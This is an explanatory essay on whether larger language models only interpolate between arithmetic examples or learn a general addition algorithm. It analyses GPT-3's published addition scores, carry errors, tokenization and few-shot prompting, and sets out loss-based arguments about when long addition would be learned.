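# Weak and strong scaling views of arithmetic in large language models

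## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do simple sums although nobody had trained it specifically to do them. It added two-digit numbers almost without error but failed more often as the numbers got longer. This left open whether a larger model would only make the same mistakes less often and handle somewhat longer numbers, or whether at some size it would learn the method taught in school, which works for numbers of any length.

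A comment in an online forum discussion of GPT-3 named these two possibilities and made a forecast for each. On the "weak scaling" view, the existing trend continues: GPT-4 would practically always carry the 1 in 3-digit sums and would start to do well on 5-digit sums, but would still often fail to carry the 1 across several places. On this view, more data and computing power improve interpolation between the examples in the training text, including the rarer ones, which is enough to make a model better at predicting text. On the "strong scaling" view, the model learns to extrapolate far beyond its training examples. GPT-5, if not GPT-4, would easily add 15-digit numbers even if its training data contained no additions of 10 or more digits, because at some point the best way to predict text with sums in it is to run an algorithm for addition. The commenter thought the weak view more likely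 for many sorts of task, but still expected very impressive models that would need enormous amounts of data.

Someone who holds the strong view could accept everything the weak view predicts for GPT-4. The views disagree about a model whose training data lacks long sums, which makes them hard to test on commercial models. If GPT-5 adds 15-digit numbers correctly, this supports the strong view only to the extent that its training text lacked 15-digit sums.

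The terms "weak" and "strong" also have other meanings. In parallel computing, "strong scaling" and "weak scaling" describe how a program speeds up on more processors when the problem stays the same size or grows with the number of processors, respectively. That usage is unrelated to this dispute. In a more closely related usage, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, use "weak" for the claim that error rates fall as a power law of computing power and "strong" for the claim that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as error rates fall. They argue that nobody can falsify the strong claim because it does not predict which abilities will appear or when. This objection largely does not apply to the forum comment's version, which specifies an ability, a length and a model.

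### Predicting tokens

GPT-3 and nearly all its successors are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a few digits, and models differ in how they split numbers. The open models tested in *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) include Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write 402 as three tokens, one for each digit, and Llama-3-8B, which writes it as one. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, and any one or two left over form a shorter last token. GPT-5 therefore reads 44444 as 444 followed by 44.

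During training, the model is given a vast amount of text. At each token, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that comes next. The loss is the average penalty over these predictions. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is one half, and about 2.3 when *p* is one tenth. A web page containing "147 + 255 = 402" therefore trains the model slightly in arithmetic, because giving 402 a higher probability after the equals sign lowers the penalty there.

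Scale here means the size of the model, its training data and its training compute (the amount of calculation that training uses), taken together. Scaling laws, which Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* describes as curves of computing resources against loss, follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly the same proportion. That loss is an average over all kinds of text, and *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an analysis of the eight model sizes in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, warns that forecasts for particular tasks do not follow directly from these laws. The loss falls smoothly on both scaling views, which differ on what a model with a lower loss has learned about arithmetic.

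A zero-shot prompt asks a trained model for a sum without giving any worked examples. In the experiments of Baeumel and colleagues, it was "147 + 255 = ". Their one-shot prompt put a solved sum first, "359 + 276 = 635; 147 + 255 = ", and a few-shot prompt has several solved sums. The examples don't change the model's weights, so any benefit comes from processing them as part of the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. "Zero-shot" describes only the prompt, and the model's training data may have included a very large number of sums.

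Most studies score by exact match, which means an answer counts only if every digit is right. It also matters whether the model answers directly or first writes out its working, the intermediate steps of the calculation. The forum comment allowed its future GPT-5 "an appropriate prompt" but doesn't specify whether a prompt that asks for working would qualify.

### Adding column by column

School addition starts at the right. Write the two operands, the numbers to be added, one under the other so that units stand under units. In each column, add the two digits and whatever carry comes in from the column to the right. Write down the last digit of that total, and if the total is 10 or more, pass a 1 to the next column on the left. With *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ for the digits in column *i*, counted from zero at the right, and *c*ᵢ for the incoming carry, the whole method is

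*T*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ,  *s*ᵢ = *T*ᵢ mod 10,  *c*ᵢ₊₁ = ⌊*T*ᵢ / 10⌋,  *c*₀ = 0,

where *s*ᵢ is the digit to write, "mod 10" takes the last digit of the total, and the brackets mean rounding down. If a carry remains after the last column, it goes at the front. Nothing in the rule depends on the number of columns. Anyone who can handle one column and remember one carry can add numbers of any length, given the patience.

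In 44,444 + 55,555, every column is 4 + 5 = 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 99,999. If the last digit of the first number changes to 5, the sum becomes 44,445 + 55,555. The units now add to 10, which leaves 0 and carries 1. The tens become 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, which also carries 1, and the same happens in every remaining column. The final carry becomes the leading 1 of the answer, 100,000. Changing one digit at the far right of one number has changed every digit of the answer and made it one digit longer.

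This causes no trouble on paper, because a person adding by hand works out the leftmost digit last. A language model writes from left to right, so unless it writes out its working, it must choose the leftmost digit before writing any of the digits that determine it. In this example, the first token is either 9 or 1 for a model with one digit per token, and either 999 or 100 with GPT-5's grouping.

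How far ahead the model has to look depends on the digits. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) sorts columns by the sum of their two digits. A sum of 8 or less never produces a carry, a sum of 10 or more always does, and a sum of exactly 9 produces one only if the column receives one. In 555 + 448, the tens and hundreds columns are both 5 + 4, so the first digit of the answer, 1,003, depends on the carry from 5 + 8 in the ones column.

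Such chains are rare in random sums. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, and two neighbouring columns both do so one time in a hundred. A shortcut that looks only one column ahead will find the right leading digit most of the time but fail on cases like 147 + 255, where the middle digits add up to 9 and produce a carry only because 7 + 5 does. High accuracy on random short sums is weak evidence for a complete rule, and a good test has to include such cases deliberately. Bie and colleagues use the term "close carry" for an error-prone column whose total is 9 or 10, so that an error of one creates or loses a carry. In both of the five-digit sums above, every column is a close carry.

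### What the training data covers

The dispute depends on the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives the usual rough definition: a system interpolates when it succeeds on new inputs within the envelope of its training data, and extrapolates when it succeeds outside that envelope. This definition is difficult to apply because the envelope is itself hard to define.

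The standard mathematical definition of interpolation and extrapolation treats each training example as a point in space. The convex hull of these points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A prediction is interpolation if its input lies inside the hull, and extrapolation otherwise.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this definition is useless for modern machine learning, because in many dimensions almost every new point falls outside the hull. They cite a theorem that, for points drawn at random from a ball in *d* dimensions, the chance of a new point landing inside the hull goes to zero as *d* grows, unless the number of training points exceeds about 2^(*d*/2)/*d*. At 100 dimensions that threshold is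 some 11 trillion points. They found the same effect in real images, using the internal representations of a trained image network. When they kept only 10 of the 512 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 dimensions the share was 14 per cent for handwritten digits, 1 per cent for ImageNet and nil for a third set. Networks still do well on such images, so being outside the hull cannot be what makes a prediction fail. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already drawn the same conclusion from the geometric definition.

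Not everyone accepts that networks therefore always extrapolate. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compressed the last hidden layer of several image classifiers from 128 dimensions to 8 or even 4 with little loss of accuracy, and the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull in the compressed space. However, closeness to training examples predicted success better than being inside the hull, so these results don't support using the hull as a criterion either. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, each about the space it considers.

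The hull is a misleading test for sums because the result depends on how one represents a sum as a point. If each sum is a point on a plane, with the two numbers being added as its coordinates, then the four sums that use only 0 and the largest 15-digit number enclose every sum of numbers up to 15 digits long. A model that had seen only those four and could then add any numbers up to that length would count as merely interpolating. If instead each possible token at each position has its own coordinate, set to 1 if the token is there and 0 if not, then every written sum is a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and no corner lies in the hull of the others. By that standard, 2 + 3 is extrapolation even for a model that has seen every other one-digit sum, and the weak view can be ruled false without an experiment.

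Defining the terms by coverage avoids this problem. From here on, interpolation means success on new problems of the lengths and kinds that the training data covers. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and a training set of a hundred thousand evenly spread pairs covers five-digit addition even though it contains only about 0.001% of them. Extrapolation means success on problems outside that coverage, especially those with longer operands. The usual measure is length generalization, which *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) defines as the ability to generalize from shorter to longer inputs.

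Training data can leave out kinds of problem as well as lengths. Freeborn retells an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network, using only even numbers, to return whatever number it received. It worked on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones, although 7 lies between 6 and 8. Sparse data seems most likely to leave out sums with long carry chains. The early models of Quirke and colleagues, small transformers trained only on arithmetic, failed on these sums until the researchers added more of them to the training data. A model can thus fail on sums of a length that its training data covers well. Coverage is also a matter of degree, and a web-sized data set with a handful of 12-digit sums is a borderline case.

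The cleanest way around that border is to deliberately remove some operand lengths from the training data, so that success on these held-out lengths cannot come from examples. The forum commenter imagined doing this for GPT-5. Researchers can do it easily with small models whose training data they generate themselves. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), for example, models train on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and are tested at 20, 25 and so on up to 60 digits, with credit only for a wholly correct output.

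A longer sum differs from the training examples in both its layout and the amount of arithmetic it needs. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) tests these differences separately. The models train on two-digit sums in a fixed layout, such as 49+07=056. One test set keeps the values below 100 but writes them in the three-digit layout. Others contain genuine three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds (241 + 320), with one (289 + 173), or with a carry that creates a new leading digit (782 + 289). If a model fails when only the layout changes, that failure doesn't show whether it can carry.

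### Representing, finding and executing a rule

The question "Will a large enough model learn to add?" combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the network can represent a rule for addition, meaning that some setting of its weights would carry out the rule. The second is whether training finds such a setting. The third is whether a model that has learned the rule applies it without errors.

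Theorists have worked mostly on representation. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compare seven theories of what transformers can do, six of which concern only whether a suitable transformer exists. In their experiments, predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. They explain that an "easy" prediction tends to rest on a solution a theorist built by hand, which training is not guaranteed to find. Their example is parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. Transformers failed to fit even the training examples, which suggests that the obstacle lay in the training process, regardless of what the network could represent in principle. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) also names connecting formal results to real trained models as a central challenge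 for the field. A proof that a transformer can represent addition would remove one objection to the strong view, but it would not settle the main disagreement, which is about what training finds.

Slips are easy to mistake for ignorance of the rule. Suppose a model follows the right method but gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of correctly answering a sum with *n* close carries is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Bie and colleagues found this formula largely consistent with the carry errors of current models. If *p* is 1 per cent, the model gets 95 per cent of sums with five close carries right, but only about 60 per cent of those with fifty. Its accuracy falls as the numbers get longer, even though its method stays the same.

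*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers one way to tell whether a model keeps the same method as the numbers get longer. Its formula for accumulated errors assumes that it does. When adding numbers of equal length, a Gemini Flash model and a DeepSeek model followed the predicted curve, but Gemini Pro did not. All three followed it when the prompt made them break the numbers into lists of digits and use one set procedure. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro, without such instructions, may switch methods from one length to another. This inference from the shape of a curve is fairly indirect, but it does show that a falling score can have more than one cause.

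Under the weak view, accuracy should also decline gradually as the numbers grow, because long sums are presumably rarer in ordinary text than short ones and a model that only interpolates would have fewer examples to draw on. On a graph of accuracy against length, this decline could look much like that of a model that has learned the rule but makes occasional errors. Testing on held-out lengths should distinguish the two. A model that relies on examples should become sharply less accurate where the examples stop, while one that has learned the rule should continue to make errors at no more than its usual rate.

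## What GPT-3 could and could not add

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on web text and books without holding out any operand lengths, so its scores cannot cleanly distinguish between the two scaling views. But the dispute began with those scores, and simple calculations on them narrow down what the model could have been doing.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight versions of GPT-3 with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters (weights), though the name usually means the largest. They gave all eight the same ten tests: addition and subtraction with two, three, four and five digits, multiplication with two digits, and a composite test on three one-digit numbers, such as 6 + (4 × 8). Each test had 2,000 random problems, worded as plain questions like "What is 48 plus 76?", and an answer had to match exactly to count as correct. The few-shot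 prompt put fifty solved problems before the question.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* draws its operands evenly from all whole numbers below 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. At each length, about 19 per cent of problems would therefore include a number shorter than the label suggests, as in the "four-digit" problem 9,923 + 617.

The tables in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* give these percentages of correct answers:

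| Test | 175 billion, no examples | 175 billion, one example | 175 billion, fifty examples | 13 billion, fifty examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| 3-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 8.4 |
| 4-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 | 0.4 |
| 5-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 0.05 |
| 2-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 | 52.4 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 | 9.2 |
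| 4-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 0.4 |
| 5-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 | 7.1 |
| One-digit composite | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 | 10.0 |

(The paper's text puts three-digit addition at 80.2 per cent, a difference of four problems in 2,000.)

Accuracy rose sharply only in the two largest models. With fifty examples, the six smallest models scored below 12 per cent on two-digit addition and below 1 per cent on three-digit addition. At 13 billion parameters, accuracy jumped to 55.5 per cent on two-digit addition but reached only 8.4 per cent on three-digit addition. At 175 billion, three-digit addition reached 80.4 per cent and four-digit addition began to work some of the time. Exact-match scoring may exaggerate these jumps because it gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Still, each large increase in size let the models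 add numbers roughly one digit longer, and the forum comment's weak view was that this trend would continue with GPT-4.

Two results would be odd if GPT-3 followed school methods. It did better at three-digit subtraction than at three-digit addition, by 13 or 14 points with each kind of prompt, although borrowing is no easier than carrying. It also failed nearly four in five of the composite problems, which use only single digits. There are only 9,000 possible composite problems, slightly fewer than the 10,000 possible two-digit additions, on which GPT-3 made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts. The low score could be because each composite problem takes two steps, such as multiplying 4 by 8 and then adding 6, and GPT-3 had to do both before writing anything. It could also be because text on the web probably contains far fewer problems of this kind.

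### What the memorization check rules out

To check whether GPT-3 succeeded because it had seen the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training data for their three-digit problems, written both in symbols ("+" and an equals sign) and in words ("plus"). They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Even if GPT-3 had copied all 17 addition answers, its score on the other 1,983 would be only about 0.2 points lower than its score on the full set.

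The search could only find sums in those forms. A forum reader pointed out that ordinary prose contains sums too, for example when a diet page gives the calories of a whole breakfast and then of each item in it. Invoices, sports results and financial tables also contain sums. GPT-3 had therefore probably seen the answers to more than 17 of the test problems, though it would need to have seen many times that number to account for some 1,600 correct answers. The subtraction results are also evidence against copying, since the search found fewer subtraction problems than addition problems, yet GPT-3 solved more of them.

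GPT-3 could still have interpolated between sums in its training data. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers below 1,000. If 17 of 2,000 random pairs turned up in the search, then roughly 8,500 of the million were in the training data in the searched forms alone, or between about 5,000 and 14,000 allowing for chance in so small a count. Spread evenly, 8,500 sums would put about one in every 11-by-11 block of neighbouring problems. Real sums are surely less evenly spread, with many round numbers, but this still looks like a kind of problem that the training data covers. Both scaling views predict that a model with that many examples to learn from would succeed on new three-digit sums.

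The check also provides no evidence about the other lengths. There are only 10,000 possible two-digit additions, so GPT-3 may have seen most of them, many repeatedly, and much of its perfect score there could come from memory. For four and five digits, the important question is how many long sums of any kind were in the training data, which can't be determined by searching for particular test problems. Brown and colleagues thought their four- and five-digit scores suggested "at least some capacity to generalize to larger numbers of digits". That would be extrapolation only if the training data lacked sums of those lengths, which they did not show.

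### Two readings of the missed carries

Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation rather than memorizing a table". People make this kind of mistake when working through a sum, whereas misremembering a table entry could produce any wrong answer.

A reader in a forum discussion of the paper drew nearly the opposite conclusion. A model that had memorized the hundred sums of two single digits and applied them column by column would also fail to carry. It would answer 48 + 76 with 114, since 8 + 6 ends in 4 and 4 + 7 makes 11. The reader wasn't sure whether to call this memorizing a table, but it is certainly less than addition. Someone replied that GPT-3 must usually carry, given its perfect score on two-digit addition. Another asked whether it ever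 carried a 1 when it shouldn't. A model that carries unreliably should make this mistake as well as miss carries, but a model that never carries could only miss them. The paper reports only the missed carries.

The scores settle part of this disagreement when compared with a calculation that appears in neither the paper nor the discussion. A model that adds each column separately and never carries, but writes out the leftmost total in full, gets a sum right only if no column except the leftmost produces a carry. Two random digits add up to 9 or less 55 per cent of the time, so the model's expected score is 0.55 to the power of one less than the number of digits. That gives 55 per cent at two digits, 30 at three, 17 at four and 9 at five.

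GPT-3 did far better than this on three-digit sums, getting 80.4 per cent right. Seventy per cent of the problems need a carry, and even if GPT-3 solved all the others, it must have got at least 72 per cent of the carry problems right. The forum reader's model cannot explain this, and copying is also an unlikely explanation because the training data contained few exact matches. GPT-3 therefore usually took account of carries, whatever method it used.

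At five digits, however, GPT-3 scored 9.3 per cent, almost exactly what a model that never carries would score, so the result is no evidence that it carried at all. The match is probably a coincidence, because a model that usually carries at three digits is unlikely to stop altogether at five, and GPT-3 could have carried correctly on some problems while making unrelated mistakes on others. At four digits, the same comparison shows only that GPT-3 solved at least about one in ten of the problems that needed a carry.

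### The fall is too steep for a fixed error rate

Perhaps GPT-3 knew the school method and slipped at a fixed rate per column. The following calculation, again not from the paper, tests this. For a three-digit score of 80.2 per cent, the success rate per column must be the cube root of 0.802, or about 0.929. The same rate then predicts

0.929⁴ ≈ 74.5 per cent at four digits and 0.929⁵ ≈ 69 per cent at five.

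GPT-3 scored 25.5 and 9.3. One can also work backwards from each score to the success rate per column that would produce it, as in the last column of this table (all figures are percentages):

| Digits | GPT-3, fifty examples | Model that never carries | Fixed 92.9% success per column | Success per column implied by GPT-3's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 86.3 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 30.3 | 80.2 | 93.0 |
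| 4 | 25.5 | 16.6 | 74.5 | 71.1 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 69.2 | 62.2 |

The implied rate falls at every step, most sharply between three and four digits. GPT-3 was also better on two-digit sums than the fixed rate predicts, so its curve is too steep at both ends to fit that rate.

The idea still fails if we count the opportunities for error differently. Suppose GPT-3 could go wrong only when passing a carry from one column to the next. A three-digit sum has two such places, a four-digit sum three and a five-digit sum four, so the predicted accuracy is about 72 per cent for four digits and 64 per cent for five. Restricting the errors to close carries, where later models make many of their mistakes, changes these predictions little, because the number of close carries in random sums grows roughly in proportion to length.

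So GPT-3, when answering directly, did not apply one method equally reliably to numbers of every length. This fits the weak view, which predicts that accuracy falls as examples become rarer. It also fits a partly learned rule, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to compute the first token of its answer, and it might handle carries well across two or three columns but badly across five. The result does not refute the strong view either, because that view predicts a general algorithm at "enough" scale without specifying that 175 billion parameters is enough.

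### How GPT-3 reads numbers

All these calculations treat a number as a row of digits, but GPT-3 did not receive numbers that way. Its tokens come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a body of text. Frequent strings become single tokens, and rarer ones are split into pieces. A recent year may be one token, while another four-digit number may be split in two at a point that depends on which pieces are common.

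Suppose the encoding splits 6204 into 62 and 04, and 1365 into 136 and 5. The first token of 6204 then counts hundreds, and the first token of 1365 counts tens. To add the numbers, the network has to know which digits each token stands for and how many places follow it. The token 136 is one entry in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and the network must learn from how that token is used that it begins with a 1 and ends with a 6. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022) point out in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, a web post from MIT, that GPT-3's method of adding probably didn't work digit by digit, because its tokens don't correspond to single digits.

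This makes the steep drop between three and four digits harder to interpret. Short numbers are more common in text and more likely to be single tokens, so a longer operand may be split irregularly as well as adding another column to the calculation. The scores do not separate the two effects. The splits might also help explain why GPT-3 did better on three-digit subtraction than on addition, since half of all sums of two random numbers below 1,000 have four digits and none of the differences do. Breaking down GPT-3's errors by answer length could test this guess.

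Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, went further and blamed the encoding for the shape of the curves of accuracy against model size. Another forum contributor had argued that accuracy stayed flat for a long stretch and then rose suddenly because the task is narrow, so a model that learns the trick of addition can easily apply it throughout. Gwern replied that the trick was decoding the notation. Once a model has memorized enough about these scrambled representations to do that, the arithmetic is straightforward. Gwern therefore predicted that if models received numbers as individual digits or characters, the curves would be much smoother and much smaller models would match the largest GPT-3. A third option was BPE-dropout, which randomly varies how a string is split so that the model sees many versions of it.

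If that is right, the smaller models' failures are better evidence about their input than about what scale can teach them. The prediction is about model size, however, not operand length. Digit tokens might also make accuracy fall more gradually as operands grow, since they would remove one difference between three-digit and four-digit problems, but a model could read every digit perfectly and still not have learned to carry across five columns. Later developers mostly split numbers more regularly, so the problem is worst in GPT-3, the model that started the argument.

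### What the fifty examples contributed

GPT-3's scores also depended heavily on the prompt. Its score on three-digit addition rose from 34 per cent with no examples to 66 with one and 80 with fifty. Either the examples taught the model something about addition, or they helped it use what it already knew.

nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who had worked extensively with GPT-2, raised this problem in a critical post days after the paper came out in May 2020. Suppose that the model is really working out the sums. It may have picked up ordinary arithmetic from its training text, in which case it shouldn't need examples to tell it that "plus" has its usual meaning. Or it may have a general ability to work out the rules of unfamiliar symbol systems, of which arithmetic is one case. Then the examples would matter a great deal, but such an ability would be remarkable in a model trained on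 text, and nostalgebraist doubted that the paper's authors meant to claim it. They more likely had in mind a division between knowing how to add and knowing that addition is what the prompt wants.

On that account, fifty examples are far more than necessary. nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could rule out that the first forty-nine had not: "Trollish formal systems that look like addition 98% of the time?"

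Several readers defended the more ambitious interpretation. One thought GPT-3 could work out what addition is from the fifty examples. But GPT-3 got 77 per cent of two-digit sums right with no examples, so this can't be right as stated. Another reader took the size of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores as a sign of a general ability to detect and continue patterns in the prompt. This reader wondered whether 500 examples might do for four-digit sums what fifty did for three-digit sums, though GPT-3's prompt had room for only 2,048 tokens. A third thought general reasoning was the simplest explanation because it would also account for GPT-3's success at analogies and at using invented words.

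The scores partly support both views. If examples only identify the task, the first one should produce nearly all the gain. At two digits, it accounts for 98 per cent of the total gain from fifty examples, but its share drops to 68 per cent at three digits, 47 at four and 32 at five. The task is the same at every length, so the drop is hard to explain if the examples only identify it. They might still help without teaching addition, for instance by showing how long the answers usually are.

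The smaller models' results are hard to reconcile with the opposite idea, that the examples teach addition, because these models sometimes did worse when given more examples. GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got 73.0 per cent of two-digit additions right after one example but only 55.5 per cent after fifty. Its score on three-digit addition fell from 15.4 to 8.4 per cent. The models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters also did worse at two-digit addition with fifty examples than with one, although all three sizes improved at two-digit subtraction.

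nostalgebraist proposed a test in the discussion that followed: give the model invented arithmetics, in which the symbols follow different rules. A general reasoner should do about as well on these as on real arithmetic, and its accuracy should depend on how complicated the rules are, whatever their resemblance to ordinary addition. One reader agreed but wanted the prompt to make plain that the operation was made up. Another noted that plenty of people would fail, since IQ tests use similar puzzles. Failure would therefore not show that a model cannot reason, but success would be hard to explain by familiarity with sums.

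Brown and colleagues left the question open. They described a spectrum from recognizing a task seen in training to learning a skill from scratch, and thought that GPT-3's place on it might vary by task. They thought unscrambling words probably involved new learning, while translation clearly had to be learned in training. They did not say where arithmetic falls on the spectrum, only that the lower scores with fewer examples suggested that adapting to the task, "or at the very least recognition of the task", was important.

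Two years later, Akyürek and Akyürek tested something close to an invented arithmetic, though they changed only the notation. They gave Codex, a version of GPT-3 for writing computer code, three solved sums in the prompt and tested it on 100 problems at each length. Codex could add numbers written normally, but few-shot prompting failed when they put commas or spaces between the digits in both the solved examples and the question, so that 134 became something like 1,3,4.

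A person who can add would need at most one example to see that the commas make no difference. The model's ability evidently depended on the format in which numbers usually appeared, and three examples were not enough to extend it to another. This supports the view that examples mostly call up a familiar task. It is also some evidence against a general addition algorithm in this model, because such an algorithm should work on digits wherever they appear. A smaller change, replacing the usual prompt's "plus" with "+", also lowered accuracy on seven-digit sums.

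The delimiters are also relevant to Gwern's explanation because they separate the digits and so remove the irregular splits. If those splits had been the only obstacle, accuracy should have gone up. But the model had learned arithmetic from numbers in their ordinary form, and its training data presumably contained few sums with a comma after every digit, a notation that looks more like a list. Gwern's prediction is about what a model would learn if it were trained on separate digits from the start, and changing the prompt of an already trained model cannot test that.

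## The weak scaling view, that scale fills the gaps between examples

Codex could add numbers written in the usual way but failed when commas separated the digits. The weak scaling view is that language models typically behave this way. They do well on problems near examples they have seen, and scale leaves fewer problems far from any example. The forum comment stated this view in a few sentences, but other writers had argued for something similar at greater length, though mostly about other networks or skills.

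### Marcus, Chollet and nostalgebraist

Gary Marcus made his version of the argument in 1998, about networks far smaller than GPT-3. In his experiment with even numbers, the network read and wrote numbers in binary, so the last digit of every training example was 0. Training adjusts the connections into each output separately. The output for the last digit only ever had to produce 0, so it learned to produce 0 whatever the input, and more even numbers would not have helped. Marcus concluded that such networks generalize within their "training space" and fail outside it. A sum longer than any in the training data poses a similar problem, because it puts digits in positions that were always empty during training. The mechanism does not carry over exactly to transformers, which apply the same weights at every position, unlike Marcus's network. Marcus was still making the argument about large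 language models in 2025.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 essay on the limits of deep learning. He described a trained network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations from inputs to outputs. Such a network generalizes to inputs close to its training examples, whereas people can handle situations quite unlike any they have met. Chollet thought networks were particularly ill-suited to step-by-step procedures, and gave sorting a list as an example of something extremely hard for them to learn. He partly changed his position in December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 model did well on his own test of novel puzzles, and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He suspected that it did so by searching through possible chains of written reasoning, so his change of position applies more to models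 that write out their working than to models that answer directly.

The fullest statement of this view for GPT-style models is nostalgebraist's *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), an unfinished draft with notes added four months later. It argues that scaling mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have, so larger models succeed more often and for longer stretches. Ability rises gradually, and nostalgebraist knew of only one case where scale seemed to produce a sudden gain, which was GPT-3's arithmetic. The added notes withdraw some of this, because early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, had since shown sudden jumps on other tasks at around 100 billion parameters.

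In the discussion below the post, janus, another pseudonymous writer on language models, reported an experiment on sorting lists of five whole numbers. GPT-3 sorted 28 per cent of them correctly after a plain description of the task, 50 per cent after ten solved examples, and 76 per cent when the prompt looked like documentation for the Python programming language and had no solved examples. nostalgebraist suspected that GPT-3 had stored, in heavily compressed form, many programming tutorials that showed a short list before and after sorting, and that it contained nothing like a sorting algorithm. On this view, averaging over those memories would usually sort a short list of small numbers, even if GPT-3 had not learned that a list can have any length. nostalgebraist took the unreliability as evidence, since a real sorting routine should work equally well whether or not the prompt looks like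 documentation.

The same account would fit GPT-3's sums quite well. But nostalgebraist guessed that the model might instead do arithmetic in several steps, spread over successive layers, with some chance of failure at each. He or she also conceded that models at a large enough scale "will have to do the right thing or they'll stop progressing", but thought there was so much left to learn by memorization that this point could be a long way off. The disagreement with the strong view is then about how soon a general method becomes more useful than further memorization.

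### How little a long sum adds to the loss

A new skill lowers a model's loss by the share of tokens it affects multiplied by the average drop in loss on those tokens. Long sums make up a very small share of tokens. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the numbers in training text as mostly round numbers, common dates and small integers, with long operands "vastly underrepresented".

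To see what follows, suppose that one token in a billion belongs to the answer of a sum with operands of ten or more digits. This share is invented, and nobody should take it as an estimate. Suppose also that each such token holds three digits, and that a model unable to add gives every possibility an equal chance of 1 in 1,000. Its penalty on each token is −ln(1/1000), or about 6.9. A model that adds perfectly has a penalty of nearly zero there. Learning long addition therefore lowers the average loss by

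10⁻⁹ × 6.9 = 6.9 × 10⁻⁹.

Suppose a common word makes up one token in a hundred, and the model raises its average probability for that word from 50 to 51 per cent. The penalty each time the word appears falls by only 0.02, but the average loss falls by 0.0002, nearly 30,000 times as much as from learning long addition. Training that reduces the loss will make a huge number of such small improvements before the model learns long addition.

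One can also express the gain as a number of parameters. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) cites earlier measurements in which the loss of GPT-style models falls roughly as *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is the number of parameters. If the average loss is about 2, a model of GPT-3's size would get the same 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ reduction from about 8,000 extra parameters put to general use. An addition circuit is a better use of parameters only if it needs fewer than that. With an invented share of one token in ten million, the break-even point rises to about 800,000. This comparison is crude, but it shows that the size of the circuit matters as well as the rarity of addition.

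Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the idea that frequent skills come first into a theory. They suppose that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, and that it learns the most frequently used chunks first. If the frequencies follow a power law, so does the loss. The model also assumes that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the data calls for it, as *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) explains, so a skill needed a thousand times less often takes a thousand times as long. (The fit is imperfect. The model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls over the course of training.)

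On this theory, a model learns a rare skill late, but it can learn the whole skill suddenly. The loss argument therefore implies only that rare skills are delayed, and someone who holds the strong view could accept this and reply that models need more scale. The argument supports the weak view only if long sums are a separate skill from short ones. If one circuit handled both, every sum on the web would help train it, and the rarity of long sums would hardly matter.

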